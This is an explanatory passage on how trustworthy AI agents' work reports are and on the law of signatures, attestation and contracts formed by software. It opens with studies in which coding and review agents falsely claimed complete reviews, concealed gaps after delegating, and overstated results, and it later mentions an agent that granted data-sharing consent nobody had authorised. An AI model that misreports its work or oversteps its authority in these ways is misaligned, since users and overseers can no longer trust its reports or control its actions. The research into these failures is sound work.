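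Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the collections, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more (76.8%), but their users knew to look further. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates don't apply to ordinary tasks.

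They also tested delegation by requiring six of the models to use subagents, helper agents that each take part of the work. More runs then covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. A main agent that writes "all files reviewed" after delegating is partly repeating its subagents' reports. Similarly, a purchasing agent that has asked another agent to place an order has only the other agent's report of success, unless it looks up the order itself.

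Errors in everyday programming work are often subtler. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. They separately sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated what the work had achieved.

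Many of these claims accompanied real actions. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the proposal the user wanted updated hadn't changed. In another, an agent reported a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the old one. An investigator looking for a missing tool call would find nothing wrong in either case. To verify "order placed", an investigator has to check that the call succeeded, that it went to the right supplier for the right goods, and that the order exists in the supplier's system.

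Reports also leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their logs, using the same collection of programming sessions as Yang and colleagues. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. That isn't a fault in itself, because the typical session had 59 actions and few readers would want an account of each one.

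Their more surprising result concerns which actions a report implies. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. The repair index is:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

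Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, reads it again and stops, but reports that it read, edited and tested. The report shares three of its three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than the log. Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, so reports generally weren't closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. An investigator should therefore be most careful with the final message when the agent departed far from its plan. However, the index compares only the order of steps, and a report can match the plan and still be accurate about the result.

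Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, but its judgments agreed poorly with hand coding (kappa 0.185). The model accepted 67% of 99 sampled claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. The human coder rejected "All tests pass", for example, because the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall rate of unsupported claims.

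Yang and colleagues had more success with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and a list of the kinds of error to look for. Their detector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7%. Some of the remaining disagreements are about how much evidence a claim needs. In one session, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file hadn't existed before, the command normally creates it, and the command had succeeded, so the human annotators accepted the claim. The detector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file was there.

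## Signature and attestation: what a person adds by signing

A supplier that doubts the purchasing agent's message "finance has approved this order" can ask for a signed approval. The wording may not change, but a signature identifies a person, shows that they mean to adopt the record's contents, and marks when they did so. The approval form is a draft that the finance director can change or throw away until she signs it. Once she has signed and sent it, the firm can't plausibly tell the supplier that it was still deciding.

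A signer's responsibility depends on the purpose of the signature. A warehouse clerk who signs for a delivery confirms that the boxes arrived, not that the price was right. A 1997 FDA rule requires signed electronic records in FDA-regulated industries to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Drug companies have therefore labelled signatures by the type of act they represent for almost three decades.

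### Electronic signatures in American law

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, Title 15) defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process, attached to or logically associated with a record, that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, uses almost the same words.

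Neither definition requires encryption or any other particular technology. UETA's drafters expected that a typed name at the end of an e-mail, a voice on an answering machine or a click on "I agree" could each be a signature, but only if the person meant it as one. Whether someone signed is a question of fact, which a court may have to decide from the surrounding circumstances.

Under E-SIGN, a "person" can be an individual, a corporation, a government agency or any other legal or commercial entity. The list doesn't include software, which the act defines separately as an "electronic agent" when it acts or responds without an individual's review at the time. So although the purchasing agent can type a name, only the manager or the firm can be the signer.

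When software types a name, it can be hard to tell whose intent, if anyone's, is behind it. If the manager dictates a message and tells the agent to put the manager's name at the end, the intent is the manager's. If the manager told it months ago to sign all routine orders that way, the manager never saw this order, and any intent has to come from the earlier instruction. UETA's official comment supports that reading because, as Proskauer explains, under it the required intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". But if the agent adds the finance director's name because approvals usually carry one, the director has adopted nothing and hasn't signed.

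The comment works best when whoever programs the machine and whoever uses it want the same thing. Proskauer points out that a developer could build a shopping tool to favour certain retailers, in which case the programming and the use would reflect different intentions. UETA's drafters did foresee software that learns and changes its own instructions, but they left it to the courts to adapt the law. (Even a valid signature doesn't settle whether the parties made a contract, which depends on other rules.)

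### Signatures and seals in the European Union

Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014, since amended, only a natural person (a human being) can create an electronic signature. A legal person, such as a company, creates an electronic seal to secure the origin and integrity of the data. A seal on the purchase order would be evidence that the firm issued it and that nobody had altered it, but not that anyone at the firm had read it.

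The regulation also grades signatures and seals by technical security, and calls the highest grade "qualified". A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, while national law largely determines the effect of lower grades. Where a transaction requires a company's qualified seal, a qualified signature from its authorised representative is equally acceptable, but the regulation's preamble doesn't provide for using a seal in place of a required signature.

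An agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so it can't create a signature or seal of its own. But a firm can run software that applies its seal, which seems to suit an agent well, because a seal doesn't imply that a human reviewed the document. Letting the agent use the manager's qualified signature is harder to defend. Under the regulation, signatories should keep sole control over the data that creates their signatures, even when a service provider manages the equipment. A manager who lets an agent decide when to sign has arguably given up that control.

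American law doesn't make this distinction. E-SIGN counts a corporation as a person, so a firm can sign as itself, and the supplier may not be able to tell from the signature whether a human was involved.

### What accountants' reports promise

A signature doesn't show how much checking the signer did. Accountants have a graded system for this. In their work, attestation usually means that an independent practitioner reports on something that another party is responsible for. Suppose the purchasing firm states that finance approved every order above $5,000 last year, and its bank wants an outside accountant to look into the claim. American professional standards offer three kinds of engagement:

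| Engagement | What the accountant does | What the report might state | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out specific steps that the client has agreed to | "We selected 40 orders and found approvals for 38" | None, only findings |
| Review | Mainly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit | "We are not aware of any material changes the statement needs" | Limited |
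| Examination | Gathers enough evidence to support an opinion | "In our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects" | Reasonable, meaning high but not absolute |

The findings in an agreed-upon procedures report resemble observations. The accountant sets out the steps and the results, and the bank draws its own conclusion. An agent reports similarly when it writes "I searched the approvals folder for this order number and found no record". The opinion at the end of an examination resembles an assertion, because the accountant has to answer for it. The conclusion of a review is closer to "I found nothing to suggest that this order lacks approval". Under the four labels, that could only be classified as an assertion, with no way to mark it as weak.

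But the accountant's levels grade the work behind a conclusion, while the labels record what kind of act an output is. An accountant can't properly give an opinion without enough evidence, but an agent can assert that finance approved an order without having searched for anything.

Even a report of findings is more than an observation, because the accountant vouches that they carried out the steps as described. In the experiments by Smyth and colleagues, agents often claimed to have reviewed every file when they hadn't. A false claim like that would make a report of findings worthless. The client also agrees to the accountant's procedures, while an agent usually chooses its own searches.

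Independence is even harder to reproduce. The purchasing agent reports on its own work, and a second agent that checks it may share its weaknesses if both run on the same model. Either way, the firm controls both agents. The word "assertion" can also mislead, because auditors use it for the client's claim, not for their own conclusion about that claim.

### Sworn statements and notaries

Courts often want a statement from someone with firsthand knowledge of the facts. In US federal courts, a witness can usually sign a written declaration under penalty of perjury instead of swearing an affidavit before an official. If a party relies on the declaration to win without a trial, the witness must have personal knowledge of the facts it states. The finance director can declare "I approved this order on 3 December". A manager who has only read the agent's message can declare what the message said,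 but not that finance approved the order. The agent can't make that declaration itself, because it can't take an oath and nobody could prosecute it for perjury.

A notary attests to what they observe of the signing and does not vouch for the document's contents. In an acknowledgment, the signer appears before the notary, in person or, where the law allows it, by video. The notary checks the signer's identity, and the signer confirms that the signature is theirs. In a jurat, the signer also swears that the contents are true and signs in front of the notary. In either case, a notarised statement that finance approved the order can be false without any fault on the notary's part.

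### Lawyers who signed what AI had written

Court filings are the best-documented case of people signing text that AI helped to write. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs, files, submits or later argues for a paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis in law and its factual claims have evidence behind them. They don't need personal knowledge of the facts, since lawyers rarely witness the events they write about. The rule also applies to people who represent themselves.

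The first prominent case of AI-invented citations was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers in New York relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin counts ten of them in his database *AI Hallucination Cases*. The lawyers took nearly three months to admit where the cases had come from. The judge fined them $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The court reasoned that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'", so it can't support an argument under Rule 11.

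Later decisions dealt with people who had signed without reading. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) concerned a motion with three lawyers' electronic signatures, filed in a suit against Walmart. One of the lawyers had uploaded his draft to his firm's AI tool with requests such as "add more case law". Eight of the nine cases the motion cited didn't exist. The other two had relied on his reputation and apparently never received a copy before he filed it.

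The court held that all three had violated Rule 11, because a signer can't delegate the duty to inquire. It would not have helped the two to argue that they had only given general permission to use their signatures, or had only known that their colleague was adding them to filings. That reasoning would be a problem for a manager whose agent signs routine orders under a standing instruction, although Rule 11 applies only to court papers.

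In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, Judge Kearney (2026) considered a motion containing at least eight citations that were false or didn't support the argument. Two lawyers had signed it. The first signer, from New York, had given the research to a new law clerk with three business days left to file. She told the clerk to double-check the citations and accepted the clerk's assurance that this was done. The clerk had used two AI research tools from LexisNexis, a major legal publisher. The second signer, a Pennsylvania lawyer whom the court's rules required as local co-counsel, "simply signed his name".

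The New York lawyer argued that she had taken reasonable steps. Kearney disagreed and held that the duty applies "regardless of workflow, staffing model, or internal delegation". A signer represents that the paper is sound and, in words Kearney quoted from the Supreme Court, that "he personally has applied his own judgment". The clerk's assurance was worth little because it came from the person whose work needed checking. An agent's report that it has verified its own citations has the same weakness.

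A signer who uses specialist tools still needs to read the cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may well do better, but a signer can't tell which citations are wrong without looking them up.

The duty to verify doesn't depend on whether AI was used. In March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens* for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. It also ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal and double costs. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court made no express finding that they had used AI and stressed that a lawyer must personally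 read and verify every citation, however generated. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) lists the grounds as the appellate rule on frivolous appeals and the court's inherent authority, not Rule 11.

### Whether the duty is fair, and whether it works

Unlike many users who approve an agent's commands, a lawyer has the training to check a document and can refuse to sign it, so these rulings are less harsh than they may seem. Judges also consider the signer's position when setting the penalty. In *Lifetime Well*, Kearney fined the New York lawyer but not the local one, who had accepted responsibility and changed how he reviewed filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a similar outcome in Delaware, where the local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

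Some courts have been more severe with those who only signed. Kearney describes one case in which the lawyer who drafted the text with ChatGPT paid $3,000, while the co-counsel who signed it without their usual checks paid $10,000.

A signature makes it easy to find out who must answer for a filing, but it is less clear that signing makes people check what they file. Known cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings grew quickly even though courts were already punishing signers. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's count at 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the count had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

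Quarterly case counts have started to fall since the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would bring it to about 200, although some decisions probably reach the database late. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which would mean that changes in signers' behavior contributed less.

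The count can't settle the question, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. Charlotin mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and many of these involve people without a lawyer. A few involve officials. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. The arbitrator's signature gave the award formal status but couldn't make up for the false citations.

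Some rule-makers now want a more specific promise. UNC Law Library reports that one state has changed its court rules to require verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers arguably had to check this already, but a statement that names the check may be harder to sign without thinking than one that only implies a general duty of inquiry.

### Cryptographic signatures and remote attestation

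Engineers use "signature" and "attestation" in a different sense. A program makes a cryptographic signature by combining a document with a secret key to produce a code. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the code was made with the secret key and that the document hasn't changed since. The check doesn't show whether anyone intended to sign. UETA's official comments point out that a person may use such a key to sign a contract, or only to get into a computer system without intending to sign anything.

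The signature note on the government's electronic copy of the E-SIGN definitions attests that the document "has not been altered since it was disseminated" by the Government Publishing Office. If the office had introduced a misprint before publishing the file, the signature would still be valid.

Remote attestation concerns the state of a machine. Typically, a protected component in a device measures which software is running and signs the result, and a distant computer compares that result with an expected value. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft internet specification that expired in November 2026, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose using remote attestation for agents. The record of an action would carry evidence of what was running at the time, and in what configuration. They also count weaker forms as attestation, including an agent's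 signed statement about its own actions.

Each mark would tell the supplier something different about the message "finance has approved this order":

| Mark on the message | What the supplier learns | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic signature with the agent's key | Someone or something with the key signed these words, and nobody has changed them since | The agent invented the approval, or someone stole the key |
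| Remote attestation | The expected software was running | The expected software invented the approval |
| The firm's electronic seal | The firm issued the message | Nobody at the firm read it |
| The finance director's typed name, meant as a signature | The director adopts the statement and answers for it | The director didn't check, or someone else typed the name |

The technical and legal kinds of signature can support each other. If the finance director signs the approval with a key that only she controls, the supplier gets both her commitment and strong evidence that it is hers. The cryptographic signature on an agent's message also makes it harder for the firm to deny in a dispute that its system sent the message. But if the firm describes every such message as "attested", a supplier who knows the word from accounting could easily conclude that somebody has checked with finance, when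 a server has only confirmed which program was running.

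## When an agent's output binds its principal in law

The firm can owe $5,400 for the order without a finance director's signed approval, though such approval would be good evidence that the firm agreed to it. To decide whether two parties agreed, courts in common-law countries such as the United States and Singapore look mainly at what each side's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person on the other side. The firm may therefore have to pay even if the manager learns of the order only later and objects to it.

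An agent's output can cost its principal money in two ways. An order or a promise may become part of a contract, which the principal has to perform. A false statement, such as "finance has approved this order", may oblige the principal to compensate someone who relied on it, even if there is no contract.

An order is usually only an offer to buy, which the supplier accepts by confirming it or shipping the goods. Until then the firm can normally withdraw it, so a manager who spots the problem within minutes may be able to cancel without a dispute. The rules on whether an agent's order binds the firm matter once the supplier has accepted.

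### Contracts that no human reviewed

Besides signatures, UETA covers contracts made by an "electronic agent", its term for software that acts without an individual's review. The definition predates language models, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes it as broad enough to cover AI systems that find and buy goods on their own.

Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is the state's version of UETA's rule on human review. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, for instance when the person clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the sale. The firm therefore can't escape the order merely because its manager never saw it. But section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law, so it doesn't establish that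 the firm agreed to buy 450 units.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record such as the order is attributable to the firm if it was the firm's act. The supplier can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. For example, it might show that the order came through the firm's account with the firm's password. UETA's official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool, so the agent's actions are the acts of the person who uses it.

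Section 10 deals with errors and has two rules that can release a party:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught.
- An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the result if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it.

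Other errors fall under ordinary law, including the law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule for individuals as letting people get out of purchases an AI agent made for them if they had no chance to correct errors. That reading seems broader than the rule's wording, which protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's automated website. In the warehouse case, no individual mistyped anything, and the buyer's own software exceeded the limit.

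The rule on agreed procedures is more promising. If the supplier had agreed with the firm to ask for confirmation of any order above $5,000 but did not, the firm could argue that the check would have caught the error.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The AI company TinyFish points out in its newsletter that the act doesn't explain what makes an action attributable. A Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left that question to existing common-law principles.

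The gap hardly matters for a program that reorders stock whenever it falls below a fixed number, because someone chose the number. It matters more when software fills in steps that nobody specified. TinyFish describes an experiment in which researchers told an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent concluded that it also had to consent to sharing the user's data for personalised advertising, and did so without asking. The user had authorised only the subscription.

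According to TinyFish, a working group's memorandum to UETA's drafters in 1999, before the act was final, proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". UETA contains no such list, so a firm whose agent acts unpredictably has to find its defence in the general law of contract, mistake or agency.

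### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade-law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The Model Law is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. It covers systems that act without human review, including "non-deterministic" ones, which can produce different outputs from the same input.

The Model Law applies to "actions" connected with forming or performing a contract. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the official guide that the term covers any statement, demand, notice or request, as well as offers and acceptances. The order, the promise to pay and the message about finance would therefore all be actions, although they have different labels. The drafters avoided the word "decision" in the rule on legal recognition because it might imply that software has a will of its own.

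Article 7 determines whose action it was:

1. If the parties agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome isn't enough, by itself, to prevent attribution.
4. Other law determines the legal consequences, including liability.

The guide lists facts that may help to identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. All point to the purchasing firm. The software vendor isn't the buyer merely because it runs the servers, though the firm may have a separate claim against the vendor if the product was faulty. Attribution doesn't depend on whether anyone at the firm knew about the particular order.

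Article 8, which is optional, softens this result. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier can't rely on an action attributed to the firm if both of these are true:

- the firm could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

If the article applies, the supplier can't use the action to show that a contract exists, that it contains a particular term, or that the firm broke it. But by default, whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output, so the firm's surprise is not enough unless the supplier knew the action was unexpected.

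Some delegates thought a special rule was unnecessary because many legal systems already let a party out of a contract for certain mistakes. Article 8 also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same contract law to people and machines. The Model Law gives no equivalent defence to an employee who orders too much, which is a fair reason for some countries to leave the article out.

#### Which countries have enacted it

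UNCITRAL's (2026) overview table of enactments, issued on 1 September 2026, has no column for the 2024 Model Law, so it doesn't show whether any country has adopted that law. Related laws are progressing, but some omit the rules on attribution.

Mauritius's *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* provides that a contract isn't invalid solely because no person reviewed what the automated systems did. It also lets people withdraw certain typing errors. But it has no counterpart to Article 7 or Article 8, and its sections take effect only on dates that the government proclaims.

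The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, published its own Model Law on Digital Trade in September 2025. Atkinson (2026) describes sections that follow UNCITRAL's rules on automated contracts, along with one on attribution and another on input errors. St Kitts and Nevis was the first member to begin adopting it, opening a consultation in November 2025.

UNCITRAL is also combining its texts on electronic commerce. In a May 2026 note, its secretariat reproduced both articles in a draft and suggested that the attribution rule could also apply outside contracts (UNCITRAL, 2026). If countries adopted that version, the firm would find it hard to deny that its agent's false statement was its own, even when no sale was under discussion. Other law would still determine whether the firm was liable for the statement.

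### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Article 8 and the law of mistake both depend on what someone knew, which is hard to establish when no person was watching. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange's software off from current market prices. The exchange then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying ether for them from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2's program had offered ether at 10 bitcoin because its programmer had chosen that figure as a fallback for when market data ran short. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

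Quoine argued that the customers would never have agreed to such a price and that B2C2 knew or should have known this. The majority reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A party can escape a contract for its own mistake about a term only if the other side knew of the mistake or, under a more flexible rule, should have known of it and behaved unfairly.
2. A program that always follows its instructions has no knowledge of its own, so the relevant state of mind is the programmer's.
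3. The programmer had not expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and had not set out to exploit such a buyer.
4. In any case, the customers were wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts.

B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

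As TinyFish notes, the court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. The programmer of a language model didn't choose a fallback price for ether or decide how to answer a particular purchase order. If the supplier's own AI agent reads an e-mail saying "our limit is $5,000" and accepts a $5,400 order anyway, a court would learn almost nothing from the programmer's state of mind. Mance's question would be easier to answer, because the court could consider what a reasonable supplier would have understood from the same e-mail.

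UNCITRAL's drafters considered giving judges a list of factors for such cases. One proposal was to infer a party's state of mind from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. The drafters left the matter to the courts, partly because existing rules differ so much between countries.

### Statements that customers rely on

A company may have to pay for a false statement by its software even if the statement was never a term of a contract. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused the claim.

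The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a claim that has five elements:

| Element | In *Moffatt* | For "finance has approved this order" |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker owed the hearer a duty of care | The airline owed one to its customer | Likely if the firm is asking the supplier for credit |
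| The statement was untrue or misleading | The discount couldn't be claimed afterwards | Nobody in finance had approved the order |
| The speaker was careless | The airline didn't take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate | The firm let the agent mention approvals without checking its records |
| The hearer reasonably relied on it | Moffatt bought a ticket | The supplier shipped the goods |
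| The reliance caused a loss | He paid more than the bereavement fare | The supplier isn't paid, or pays to get the goods back |

The chatbot had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also depended on the company's carelessness, so another company with strong safeguards might win a similar case. Even so, it has remained influential, and in July 2026 PYMNTS still presented it as the ruling that made companies' legal exposure clear.

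If the order is valid, the supplier has little need for such a claim because it can sue for the $5,400. The claim matters if the firm gets out of the contract after the supplier has packed and shipped the goods. The supplier could then recover what it lost by believing the message.

#### How far disclaimers work

Warnings can help protect a company from liability for its AI's false statements, as in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia court. The judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and the journalist soon established that the story was untrue.

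The two cases can be reconciled. In Walters, the claim concerned a third party's reputation, and the journalist had good reasons to doubt it. Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares. The supplier is closer to Moffatt, because it is asking the firm about the firm's own approval and cannot check the answer independently.

A warning mainly affects whether it was reasonable to rely on the message. A specific warning, such as "We have not confirmed finance's approval", would probably defeat a claim based on the message, but a general notice about AI errors would be a much weaker defence.

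A warning that the agent may make mistakes protects the firm even less when the agent places an order. The firm can hardly send hundreds of orders with the same notice, take delivery of most, and then treat the expensive ones as errors. The notice could also weaken the firm's position under Article 8, because a firm that warns everyone about mistakes has trouble arguing that it could not have expected one.

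A company can also try to shift the risk by contract. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that terms placing all responsibility on users may be unconscionable, meaning so one-sided that a court refuses to enforce them. Such terms also bind only those who agreed to them, so a company can't rely on its agent's terms against a supplier that never accepted them.

Some businesses honour their AI agents' mistakes. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) mention a chief executive whose AI customer-service tools quoted wrong prices. He charged customers the quoted prices and kept testing the tools to prevent further errors.

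### The dispute over agency law

Agency law has long dealt with people who exceed their instructions. An employee has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the employer wants, based on what the employer has told them. They have apparent authority if something the employer said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe they may act for the employer. A purchasing officer with a secret $5,000 limit may therefore bind the firm to a $5,400 order. Scholars disagree about whether these rules should apply to software.

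Deborah DeMott, who was the sole Reporter for the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, thinks that an AI system isn't an agent in the legal sense. Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) summarises her article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). DeMott calls such a system "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes loyalty to the principal and may have to pay for losses. Software can't consent to that relationship and has no assets to pay with.

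DeMott still sees a use for apparent authority. If a company presents a tool to outsiders as able to deal on its behalf, the doctrine could be a basis for holding the company liable when the tool departs from its instructions. This would protect outsiders, who can't see those instructions.

Mik agrees that AI is a tool but doubts that the doctrine of apparent authority is needed. If a firm acts through a tool, it is liable as the tool's user, so a doctrine about agents adds nothing. Apparent authority also assumes that the outsider sees the agent and the principal as separate parties. Mik doubts that an Amazon customer would distinguish the company from its shopping bot, and notes that *Moffatt* treated the chatbot as part of the website. The doctrine would be even harder to apply if two AI agents dealt with each other in the background.

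Mik's objection is convincing for a chat window on a company's own site, but weaker for a purchasing agent that writes from its own e-mail address and signs as "purchasing assistant". A supplier might well see that agent as separate from the firm and wonder what it is allowed to buy.

Treating software as a legal agent could also have unwelcome effects, because a principal ordinarily counts as knowing the important facts that its agent knows. DeMott suggests that applying this rule to AI could simplify lawsuits, but it might treat a firm as knowing everything its software has processed. Mik urges caution, because the rule concerns what people know, and facts stored in a neural network are difficult to extract. A narrower rule seems workable, in which the firm counts as knowing what its agent received in a message about a particular order, but not everything in the model's training data.

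In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin more readily use the language of agency, treating AI systems as risky agents that lack intentions. According to TinyFish's summary of their view, contract law looks at outward conduct rather than private intent, so someone who deploys an AI agent to make contracts can't escape those contracts by pleading ignorance of what it did. The result is much the same as when the software is called a tool.

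*The Phantom Agent* reaches a similar position through a different argument. It argues that because courts routinely infer or assign intent to allocate responsibility, legal intent was never simply a report of someone's mental state. On this view, AI systems can be "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to human principals.

Other writers use agency law to identify problems, whether or not it solves them. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to identify problems that arise when an AI agent acts for someone. Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025) argues that existing agency law can't deal adequately with what she calls "shadow principals", but favours adapting its tools over abandoning them. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also raises the problem of shopping tools built to favour certain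 retailers through settings that users never see. If such settings led the purchasing agent to choose the supplier, the firm might have a complaint against the developer, but the supplier could still expect payment.

Desai and Riedl take a more practical approach, treating agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and using software engineering to meet it. Many of an agent's actions go through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another, and the API can restrict what the agent does. An ordering system that rejects anything above $5,000 would have stopped the purchase, whereas a human employee might respond only to the threat of dismissal. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents to respect duties of loyalty and to explain their actions early enough for users to prevent or reverse mistakes.

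This is probably the most useful of the proposals for preventing losses, but it doesn't determine who pays when a firm has no such control or the control fails. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes that question as unsettled in the United States and expects no single answer for every case.

### The $5,400 order

The table assumes that the supplier accepted the order before anyone at the firm objected. It leaves out the message about finance, which complicates some of the results. The Model Law entries apply only in countries that have enacted it.

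| Rule | Supplier doesn't know about the $5,000 limit | Supplier knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| UETA sections 9 and 14, and E-SIGN | The order is the firm's act, and the lack of human review is no defence | The same, but other law decides whether the supplier could take the order as agreement |
| UETA section 10 | No way out for the firm | A possible way out if the supplier skipped an agreed check |
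| Model Law, Article 7 | The order is the firm's action | The same |
| Model Law, Article 8 | The supplier can rely on the order | It can't, if the firm also could not reasonably have expected the order |
| Mistake, as in *Quoine* | No defence | Probably no defence, because the firm wasn't mistaken about a term |
| Apparent authority | The firm is bound if it presented the agent as able to place such orders | The firm isn't bound |
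| AI as a tool | The firm is bound | Depends on whether a reasonable supplier would think the firm meant to exceed its limit |

#### If the supplier doesn't know

The supplier will most likely win under every rule. The limit was an instruction the firm gave to its own software, and a $5,400 order for warehouse stock at the usual $12 a unit wouldn't look strange to the supplier. Under Article 8, the supplier had no reason to know that the firm didn't expect the order.

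Apparent authority is the least certain basis, because it needs some sign from the firm. A supplier has plenty of evidence if the firm has paid for twenty similar orders from the same agent, but may have little beyond the firm's e-mail address if this is the agent's first message to it. Mik's view, which treats the agent as a tool, avoids this difficulty for suppliers because the message then comes from the firm itself.

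#### If the supplier knows

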